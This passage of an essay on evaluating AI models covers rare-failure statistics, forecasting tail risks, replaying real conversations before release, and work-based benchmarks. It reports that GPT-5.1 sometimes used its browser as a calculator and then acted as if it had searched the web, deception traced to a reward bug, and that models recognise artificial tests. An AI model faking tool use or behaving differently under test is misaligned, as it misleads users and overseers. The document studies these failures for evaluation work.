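The formula is an approximation. Quantargo's *deffK*, a page of software documentation, notes that the formula assumes results vary equally in every group of cases. If the model is right on 95% of the light cases and 60% of the heavy ones, the formula gives a margin of about 6.1 points, but a calculation that treats the groups separately gives 7.0.

An evaluator can fix this by testing heavily weighted cases more often than they occur and reducing each one's weight to match. With 500 cases of each kind, each light case would have a weight of 1.9 and each heavy case a weight of 2. The expected score would stay the same, the effective sample size would rise to almost 1,000, and the margin of error would shrink from 7.0 points to 2.4. But the evaluator would need 450 more heavy cases that differ from the existing ones.

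### Failures too rare to appear in a test

A model may have no severe failures in a test. If it fails severely with probability ε on each independent trial, the chance of no severe failures in n trials is (1 − ε)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for ε gives the highest severe failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the test result. For large n, that rate is about 3/n, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

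A test of 1,000 cases with no failures is still consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.3%. At a million uses a day, that rate would produce 3,000 failures a day. To lower that upper bound to one in a million, an evaluator would need three million trials without a failure.

The trials also have to be independent. ChatGPT Health recommended emergency care in all 128 responses for the four conditions that Ramaswamy and colleagues added to their test. If the responses were independent, the upper bound on its failure rate would be about 2.3%. If the responses for each condition were either all correct or all wrong, there would be only four independent trials, and the bound would be 53%.

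Measuring a rare failure rate accurately takes even more trials. Kim and colleagues calculate that estimating a rate of one in 100,000, with a standard error of a tenth of that, takes ten million ordinary samples. They reduced the number needed by using the fact that failures cluster on certain inputs. On one type of maths problem, for example, about 82% of an OpenAI model's failures involved the fraction 2/7. They identified inputs that tend to cause failures, tested those more often and reweighted the results. In the best case, this took 156 times fewer runs than uniform sampling. They used small models and problems with about 100,000 possible versions each, and left out combinations of model and problem in which failures were too rare to study.

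A model can also give different answers to the same question, and asking each question once will miss this. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five small models whose developers had trained them to refuse such requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when asked each one once, and at least one harmful answer to 74% when asked each one 10,000 times.

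To estimate such probabilities with less computation, Angell and colleagues altered each model's internal activity so that it produced harmful answers more often, then reweighted the answers by how likely the original model was to give them. This matched brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, but it requires access to the model's internal workings and an AI judge that recognises harm. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) avoids using a second model by repeatedly shifting sampling towards the partial answers that seem most likely to end in failure.

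### Forecasting failures from smaller tests

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) try to predict failures too rare to appear in a small test. They estimate the probability that each test question produces the unwanted behaviour, including questions that haven't yet produced it. They then examine how this probability rises among the riskiest questions and extend the trend to a larger number of questions.

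Suppose that one question in 100 has at least a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, and one in 1,000 has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance. In powers of ten, the probability has gone from −4 to −3, so the exponent has shrunk by a quarter. The method assumes that it shrinks by a quarter again with each further tenfold step. For the riskiest of 10,000 questions the exponent is −2.25, a chance of about 1 in 180, and for the riskiest of 100,000 it is −1.69, or about 1 in 49. In practice, the researchers fit the trend to the ten highest probabilities in the test. With p for the probability and S for the share of questions that exceed it, they fit a straight line:

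log S = a × [−log(−log p)] + b

When Jones and colleagues used 900 questions to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72% were that close, and the forecasts were too low about a third of the time. To save computing time, most of the experiments measured the probability of one particular sentence or keyword instead of harmful answers in general. The larger sets were at most a thousand times the size of the tests, and their questions came from the same source.

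Angell and colleagues later tested these limits using their estimates of harmful answers in general. The results for 30% of 7,725 reworded requests predicted the worst-case risk in the other 70% well. This was a fairly easy test, because the larger set was little more than twice the size of the smaller one and the random split would have put versions of the same requests in both. They also found that harmless rewording could change the risk enormously. For one request to Phi-4, a Microsoft model, it raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000.

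In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) ran a harder test with real user messages that a filter had marked as toxic. They forecast the highest probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from very small to medium-sized.

They show that this happens whenever the larger set contains a rare, risky kind of input that the test lacks. In one of their artificial examples, specially optimised attacks make up 0.32% of messages. A test of 44 messages usually contains none, while a set of 891 usually contains at least one. The trend among ordinary messages is then of little use for estimating the effect of the attacks.

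Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself so that forecasts about it become accurate. On the toxic messages, this reduced the squared error of forecasts about one small model by a factor of 3.2. The idea is promising, but a model trained to look predictable on one measure of risk may fail in ways the measure doesn't cover, and the researchers recommend checking the model with measures not used in training.

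### When a better model changes the weights

All these methods need weights from actual use, which can change when a new model appears. Between two 2025 editions of Anthropic's Economic Index, the share of tasks that involved writing new code rose from 4.1% to 8.6%, while debugging fell from 16.1% to 13.3%. The users may also change. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of people using OpenAI's Codex grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026.

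People seem to need time to find new uses for better models. The company behind the code editor Cursor followed developers at 500 companies from July 2025 to March 2026, a period that included two major model releases. *Better AI models enable more ambitious work* (Melas-Kyriazi) reports that simple requests grew by 22% and complex ones by 68%, and that the shift towards complex work began only four to six weeks after the models improved. The study had no comparison group, so other changes at these companies may explain part of the growth.

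Such a shift can hide an improvement. Suppose an old model is right on 90% of simple requests and 60% of complex ones, and users send equal numbers of each, for a score of 75%. A new model is right on 92% and 64%. It would score 78% on the same mix of requests, but if requests then grow by Cursor's percentages, it scores only 75.8%. The new model is more accurate on both kinds of request, but the score rises by only 0.8 points because a larger share of the requests are complex.

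People also change how they phrase the same task when the model improves. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024) reports a December 2023 experiment in which 1,893 people were randomly assigned to versions of the image generator DALL-E and asked to reproduce a picture. Those with DALL-E 3 came closer than those with DALL-E 2. Running the prompts written for DALL-E 2 through DALL-E 3 produced 51% of the improvement, and the other 49% came from people writing different prompts for the better model. These image generators are long out of date, but a developer who tests a new model only on prompts written for an older one can still miss this part of the gain.

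If people save their hardest tasks for the strongest model, it can look worse than a weaker one. Random assignment also solves this problem. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) used an unplanned loss of access to a model as a substitute for random assignment. In June 2026, a US export control directive cut off access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days. Most of its users switched to Opus 4.8, which scored about 11 percentage points lower on the programming benchmark SWE-Bench Pro.

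Hua followed 297 of these developers and compared them with 8,908 others who had never used Fable 5. She measured the share of their pull requests, or proposed code changes, that were accepted into a project within seven days. Access to Fable 5 raised this share by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, with a range from −1.4 to +4.3. The benchmark gap did not lead to a similar gap in accepted work.

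The study's title still goes further than its evidence. These developers already had about 93% of their pull requests accepted before Fable 5 appeared, so the share had little room to rise. In a sample from the study, developers had merged 95% of the pull requests themselves, so acceptance is a weak test of quality. Fable 5 had also been available for only three days before the suspension, and developers used it for only 27% of their pull requests in the two weeks after it returned. If people take a month or more to start giving a better model harder work, as at Cursor, the study would have missed most of that change.

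A staged release can measure these effects. The developer gives the new model to randomly chosen users and leaves the rest on the old one for two or three months. By running both groups' questions through both models, it can separate the improvement on questions users already asked from the effect of users asking different questions. Comparing the groups' outcomes shows whether the people with the new model are better off. Users who would refuse to work without AI, like many in METR's second trial, may agree to keep the old model, but the comparison can't show how they would do with no AI.

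Developers who release a model to everyone at once can't compare people using different versions at the same time. *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement* (2026) proposes instead comparing users of the same version who rely on different abilities, such as coding and fiction, but its evidence comes from simulated data. According to *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026), staged releases are standard for ordinary software, but researchers have rarely studied them for AI models whose inputs change during the comparison. The Copilot developers don't add up the gains from successive experiments, because each experiment had different users, dates and comparison models.

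### Who decides what matters most

Researchers can measure how often people act on an answer, but someone has to decide how bad each mistake is. The woman with the tax return would count the penalty and the worry. The software company might count refunds and lost customers, and the tax authority might count unpaid tax. People who never used the system can also be harmed. A developer that makes these judgements alone has an interest in choosing ones that favour its product. It should therefore ask users, affected people and relevant professionals for their views, and publish its judgements before it sees the results.

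Asking people to put numbers on how harmful different mistakes are may be a poor way to learn their views. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) examines how to weight the criteria that language models use to grade answers. Weights assigned directly were only slightly better than equal weights, and on some tests they were worse. Comparing criteria in pairs and correcting inconsistencies worked better. The weights came from language models, so the result may not carry over to people judging harm, but people probably find it easier to say which of two mistakes is worse than to say how many times worse it is.

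The best statistical method also depends on the stakes. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) compared ways of estimating the probability of very rare outputs in small models. Their own method often did best when they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally. When they penalised underestimates much more, an older method that tended to exaggerate the risk could do better. An evaluator looking for catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer to overestimate their probability, while one with few staff to investigate alarms might not.

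Whatever stakes they choose, evaluators should report results for each group of similar cases beside any single score. For the tax chatbot, the company would publish how common small and large entries are, how often customers follow the advice, and how many entries they get right with and without the chatbot, each with its margin of error. A customer with only small entries could then see that the chatbot probably helps her, and one planning a large deduction could see that she would do better without it, which neither could learn from the 74.6% score alone.

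## Evaluations built from real use

The imaginary tax company could find out how common each kind of question was, how often customers followed the advice and whether it helped them. Existing evaluations usually cover only one or two of these. Some draw their cases from real conversations, so common requests count for more. Others choose tasks that employers pay for, or ask the people who would use the output whether they would accept it.

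### Replaying real conversations with a new model

A developer about to release a model already has records of what people asked the previous one. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes how Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI used such records to forecast how often a new model would misbehave in ChatGPT. They picked users' messages at random from recent conversations, cut each conversation off after the chosen message, and had the new model write the next reply. A language model then checked the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or lying about using a tool. After the release, the researchers ran the same checks on real conversations with the new model to see how accurate their forecasts had been.

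Every message has the same chance of selection, so the failure rate weights each kind of use by how common it is. It measures how often the model gives a bad reply, whether or not anyone acts on the reply.

OpenAI's older tests for forbidden content also use real messages, but ones chosen because earlier models had handled them badly. In *GPT-5.4 Thinking*, OpenAI warns that error rates on these difficult messages don't represent average use. The rates could still show whether a new model is better or worse than its predecessor, so Williams and colleagues compared the difficult messages with replayed conversations on nine kinds of forbidden content across three releases. In 13 of the 27 cases, the rate of forbidden content in real use changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The replayed conversations correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of those 13 cases, and the difficult messages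 did so in 7.

The rate of extremist content in real use rose from 0.1 per 100,000 replies with GPT-5 to 2.0 with GPT-5.1. The difficult messages didn't predict this rise, because neither model produced any extremist content in response to them. The replays predicted a smaller rise, from 0.7 to 1.3. Even a very large sample contains few cases at such low rates, so the direction of the change is more informative than its size.

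Replays can also reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator and then behaved as if it had searched the web. OpenAI, as quoted by the forum user Jayjader, traces this "calculator hacking" to a training bug that rewarded superficial use of web tools, and says it made up most of GPT-5.1's deceptive behaviour. Williams and colleagues later used an automated system to look for unfamiliar problems in replayed conversations, and it found the behaviour, so the same check would have caught it before release. However, this is only one success, and the failure was fairly common and already known when they ran the check.

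The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were a harder test, because the researchers fixed them before looking at the results. They compared the replay forecasts with the assumption that every rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2. The replay forecasts were closer than that assumption for 11 of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but no better on average. They did better on large changes, coming closer in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

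The largest error was for calculator hacking, which was predicted to occur 1.7 times per 100,000 replies but occurred 35.2 times. Most of the largest errors arose because the replays' technical set-up differed from that of the real product. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from the product's, which they have since fixed. With a perfect copy of the product, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The change in what people asked therefore mattered less than one might expect, but these were successive versions of the same chat product. A model that attracts new users or new kinds of work could change the mix of requests much more.

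Replaying the work of an agent is harder, because a new model could delete files or leak information during the test. Williams and colleagues had a second model simulate the responses of the agent's tools. They gave this model the original conversation, a copy of the code, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to some services. Another model was then asked to pick the real run from a pair, and it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, about as often as guessing would. When the simulating model didn't have the extra information, that figure was only 11.6%.

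Replays also largely avoid the problem that models can recognise artificial tests. GPT-5.2 labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.1% of replays and 5.4% of real conversations.

### What privacy rules leave out

OpenAI used conversations only from people who had let it use their data to improve its models. It removed identifying information automatically and published only overall rates. The study excluded Temporary Chats, ChatGPT Enterprise accounts and software built on OpenAI's models. For technical reasons, it also excluded conversations with attached files.

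These exclusions probably remove some of the cases with the most at stake. Someone with an embarrassing symptom may choose a Temporary Chat, and someone with a contract to sign may attach it as a file. The rates therefore describe only the ChatGPT use that OpenAI could study, and the rest could be safer or riskier.

Outside researchers can't see even that part. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested a public substitute, WildChat. It contains a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024 with people who got free access to ChatGPT and agreed to let researchers publish what they wrote.

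Williams and colleagues found that forecasts from WildChat were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's recent data. That is surprisingly good for conversations two to three years old. Sheahan and Carroll found that errors in the WildChat forecasts were about 37 times as large for failures connected with longer tasks and tools as for other failures. About two thirds of the conversations they sampled had no more than two user messages, and 3% were just a single greeting.

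### Tests chosen by economic value

Tests can also resemble real use by drawing on work that people are paid to do. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2026) takes its tasks from the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience, covering 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy. Experts compare a model's output with a professional's, without knowing which is which.

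In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reported that GPT-5.5's work was as good as or better than a professional's on 84.9% of GDPval tasks, compared with 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. Three months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reported results from GDPval-AA, a different version of the test run by the company Artificial Analysis. GDPval-AA compares models with each other and converts the results into Elo ratings, like those used in chess.

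In November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest rating on Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, at 1866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full at 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 1856. Each rating has a margin of error of about 26 points, so the three are effectively tied. Artificial Analysis anchors the scale by setting DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600. Under the usual Elo formula, Opus 5.5's 266-point lead means it would win about 82% of comparisons with that model. The rating doesn't show how often Opus 5.5 would match a human professional. Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the anchor during the year, so ratings from different versions may not be comparable.

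The Remote Labor Index tests AI systems on whole freelance projects, such as designing a ring or animating an advertisement. Its 240 projects represent over 6,000 hours of professional work worth more than $140,000, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. Human evaluators judge whether a client would accept the AI's work as at least equal to the professional's.

When the index appeared, the best AI agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 on 8.3% and GPT-5.5 on 6.3%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Newer models have appeared since.

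GPT-5.5 matched professionals on 84.9% of the tasks in one test of economically valuable work and 6.3% in another, the Remote Labor Index. The Remote Labor Index has more visual design and larger projects, and it requires agents to operate specialised software. GPT-5.5's value to a business therefore depends on which kind of work the business does. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) adds that the tasks in both tests are well defined and fairly self-contained. Even very high scores would not show that AI could do a whole job, which also includes finding out what the client wants.

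These tests use economic value more to choose tasks than to weight them. GDPval's public set has five tasks for each of its 44 occupations, regardless of how many people work in each. The main score of the Remote Labor Index counts large and small projects equally. Scale AI, which helped create the index, puts the median project value at $200, but the average is over $580, so a few large projects account for much of the money.

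Fable 5 succeeded on 38 projects (15.8%). If each were worth $200, they would make up about 5% of the total value of all the projects. The true share may well be higher, because the Center for AI Safety found that models succeeded at least as often on projects that had taken professionals longer.

The choice of weights may matter less for measuring progress. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, collected over 60,000 ratings from experienced workers, covering AI's performance on more than 6,000 text-based tasks. They found mostly broad and gradual improvement, with little sign of sudden jumps on narrow groups of tasks. If performance rises at a similar speed across tasks, different weights will give different scores but similar trends.

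Human judging of such work is expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it to match human ratings of earlier models. The AI judge then overestimated newer models. It accepted GPT-5.5's work on 17.9% of projects, almost three times the rate among human judges, and Opus 4.8's on 18.8%, more than twice the human rate. For one bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture, but its 3D model was crude. Both judges and clients have to open the 3D file to notice this.

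### Whether maintainers would accept the code

Programming benchmarks often count a model's solution as correct if it passes automated tests. SWE-bench Verified, for example, does this for 500 problems from open-source projects. A project's maintainers may still reject code that passes the tests.

For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 code changes written by AI and 47 written by people, which the projects had already accepted. Nobody told the maintainers whether a change came from a person or a model. The five models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all now superseded.

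The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, which suggests that they were inconsistent or that their standards had changed. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% would become 50%. On average, acceptance was 35 percentage points lower than the benchmark score before this adjustment and still 24 points lower after it.

The adjustment assumes that inconsistent reviewing leads maintainers to reject good AI code as often as good human code. Some maintainers may also have recognised the human changes, which would make the 68% too high. METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models. However, each model had only one attempt, which put it at a disadvantage, since a human programmer can usually revise her code after a review. METR thinks better instructions and feedback could fix many of the problems.

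The reasons for rejection ranged from poor style to code that broke something else or didn't solve the problem. The reason matters to anyone who relies on the benchmark, because a maintainer can tidy up clumsy code but may miss a subtle fault. METR also found weak evidence that acceptance was improving more slowly than the benchmark score, by 9.6 points a year. That gap shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR included only the models that had been the best at their release.

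Automated tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that programmers write tests to check one particular solution, so the tests may reject a different solution that also works. METR had maintainers review code that had failed the tests on 27 problems, and they would have accepted it in one case. In this benchmark, the tests accepted unsuitable code more often than they rejected acceptable code.

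Hua's developers had the great majority of their pull requests accepted, but they had worked with the AI on the code and usually approved it themselves. METR's maintainers judged a model's first attempt, and the code belonged to someone else. So although the results seem to conflict, the benchmark score, METR's figure and Hua's figure measure different things about the same kind of work.

Newer benchmarks judge code by whether maintainers would accept it. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes tasks that more than 20 open-source developers built from their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. The developers also set the criteria for acceptable work, including test quality and style. These criteria improve the definition of success, but the benchmark doesn't weight tasks by how often programmers need them or by how much damage a mistake would do.

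### Health conversations

HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health advice, gives some mistakes more weight than others. According to TechRound, OpenAI worked with 262 doctors from 60 countries on 5,000 realistic conversations, from worries about chest pain to routine check-ups. Doctors wrote a checklist for each conversation, with 48,562 criteria in total. Each criterion is worth up to 10 points, or carries a penalty if the answer would mislead the user. A language model grades the replies.

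Doctors can use the points to count a missing warning as worse than a missing detail, but only within a conversation. Each conversation gets a score between 0 and 1, and the overall score is the average of these, so a conversation about chest pain counts as much as one about a check-up. The designers also chose the mix of conversations, which doesn't reflect how often people ask about each problem.

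A 2026 successor, HealthBench Professional, tests clinical tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 on its own and 59.0 in ChatGPT for Clinicians. Doctors with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7. In July, OpenAI reported scores of 60.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 49.5 for GPT-5.5.

The Decoder points out that OpenAI built the test itself and that a high score doesn't necessarily carry over to clinical practice. Checklists may also favour long answers that mention everything, while a doctor may leave out what a colleague already knows. A better answer also doesn't help a clinician who rejects it. In the kidney trial, clinicians often kept a wrong answer after GPT-5 had suggested the right one, and a score for the model's replies would not include those errors.

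### Counting views instead of videos

Outside AI evaluation, YouTube has published a measure weighted by exposure since 2021. Its violative view rate is the share of views that go to videos that break the site's rules. YouTube estimates the rate by having reviewers check the videos in a random sample of views. For the last quarter of 2020, the estimate was 0.16% to 0.18%.

Counting removed videos would give a very different picture from the violative view rate. Suppose a site has 1,000 videos that break its rules, 990 with 10 views each and 10 with 100,000 each. If the site removes the 990, it has removed 99% of the violating videos, but they account for only about 1% of the views, so the violative view rate would hardly change.

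The measure ignores severity, because every view of a forbidden video counts the same. Suppose that out of every 10,000 views, 16 are of mildly offensive videos and one is of instructions for making a bomb. If these numbers change to 10 and 5, the rate falls from 0.17% to 0.15%, although the instructions get five times as many views. YouTube could solve this by publishing separate rates for different kinds of violation. The rate can also change when YouTube changes its rules, even if people watch the same videos.

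An AI company could similarly report the share of replies that contain a serious mistake, and OpenAI's replays come close to this. But people don't always rely on what they see. They may laugh at a false medical video, or read a chatbot's answer and ignore it.

### Combining tests with trials on users

In 2024, NIST, the US standards agency, began a programme called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) to study what happens when people use AI systems. In the programme, testers check whether a system can do what its developer claims, other people try to make it misbehave, and ordinary users then try it in conditions closer to everyday use.

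Using prepared tests, deliberate attacks and user trials on the same system can show where a problem arises. If a meal-planning chatbot avoids nuts in every prepared test but suggests them to users with nut allergies, the users may be describing their allergies in ways the tests didn't include. If it fails only under deliberate attack, most users have less to worry about. User trials can also show whether people notice a bad suggestion and what they do about it, which testing the model alone can't.

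NIST began with a pilot, ARIA 0.1, in which chatbots had to plan meals, help with travel or discuss television programmes without giving away the plot. It is unclear whether the programme has gone beyond this stage. The pilot's tasks had low stakes, and people in a trial don't choose their questions as they would at home. ARIA's design is therefore more useful for studying reliance than for estimating how often each problem occurs.

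### The weights each evaluation includes

The evaluations differ in what they weight and in the result they record.

| Evaluation | Frequency of use | Reliance | Stakes | Result recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's replayed conversations | Yes, for the conversations it can use | No | No, but separate rates for each failure | Whether the reply misbehaves |
| GDPval | No | No | Partly, in the choice of occupations | Whether experts rate the work as equal to a professional's |
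| Remote Labor Index | No | No | Partly, in the choice of paid projects | Whether a client would accept the work |
| METR's maintainer review | No | Partly, through a hypothetical decision | No | Whether maintainers would accept the code |
| HealthBench | No | No | Partly, through points within each conversation | Whether the reply meets doctors' criteria |
| YouTube's violative view rate | Yes, in views | No | No | Whether the video breaks the rules |
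| ARIA | No | Yes, in trials with users | No | What the system and its users do |

Evaluations rarely weight results by how much people rely on them, probably because companies' records seldom show what people decide. In METR's evaluation, maintainers did at least say what they would have done with the code. Unlike the field trials, none of these evaluations follows people long enough to show whether they ended up better or worse off.

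### Objections to weighting by use

Critics can object that evaluations built from real use let common failures hide rare harms. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, extremist content in ChatGPT rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 replies, while made-up facts rose from about 268 to 322. In a single total, the increase in extremist content would have been barely noticeable. OpenAI avoided this by reporting each kind of failure separately, which also lets readers decide how bad each one is.

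Separate rates don't help with failures too rare to appear in the sample. A sample of a million conversations would probably miss a failure that occurs once in 10 million. OpenAI's *Deployment Simulation* presents replaying more conversations as a way to cover more kinds of misbehaviour, and the sampling methods described earlier can help, but evaluators still need tests written for disasters that nobody has yet seen. Williams and colleagues present their method as an addition to such tests.

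Usage records also leave out people who stayed away, which can make a system look better than it is. Suppose a chatbot gives good answers to 90% of questions in English and 50% of questions in Somali. If one question in ten is in Somali, its use-weighted score is 86%. If Somali speakers then give up on it until only one question in 50 is in Somali, the score rises to 89.2%, even though the chatbot's answers haven't improved in either language.

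Evaluators can guard against this by weighting each group by its share of the population the system is meant to serve, which would keep the score at 86%. They can also ask former users why they left, or recruit people who have never used the system to try it on their own problems. Neither method shows exactly what these people would ask if the system worked well for them, but both are better than leaving them out of the evaluation.

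A more political objection is that companies control the data and decide which conversations to include, what counts as a failure and whether to publish the result. Williams and colleagues limited such choices by publicly registering their forecasts and scoring rules. After seeing the results, they found and disclosed two errors that had favoured their method. With these corrected, their forecasts beat those based on the difficult messages in six of nine categories, down from eight.

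That is a good sign, but outsiders still had to trust the underlying rates. Public data like WildChat allow a rough check, and companies could make that check more useful by comparing newer public collections with their own records, as Sheahan and Carroll recommend. An independent auditor with access to those records could check much more without making anyone's conversations public.

Use-weighted scores also make it harder to compare models, since a model whose users ask harder questions can look worse than a weaker one. Giving all the models the same questions avoids this problem. Sheahan and Carroll did this with 10,000 WildChat conversations and 15 models from four companies, and used GPT-5.4 to judge the replies. GPT-5.4 may have favoured OpenAI's models. Judging with a second OpenAI model produced nearly the same ranking, but this doesn't rule out that bias.

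For the 11 models in both comparisons, the ranking also matched one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented scenarios, on the order of 53 out of 55 pairs. The AI judge for the Remote Labor Index likewise ranked the models almost correctly but greatly exaggerated how often the newest ones succeeded. An artificial test may therefore be enough to show which model is better, but a user who wants to know how often it will fail her needs cases that resemble her own.
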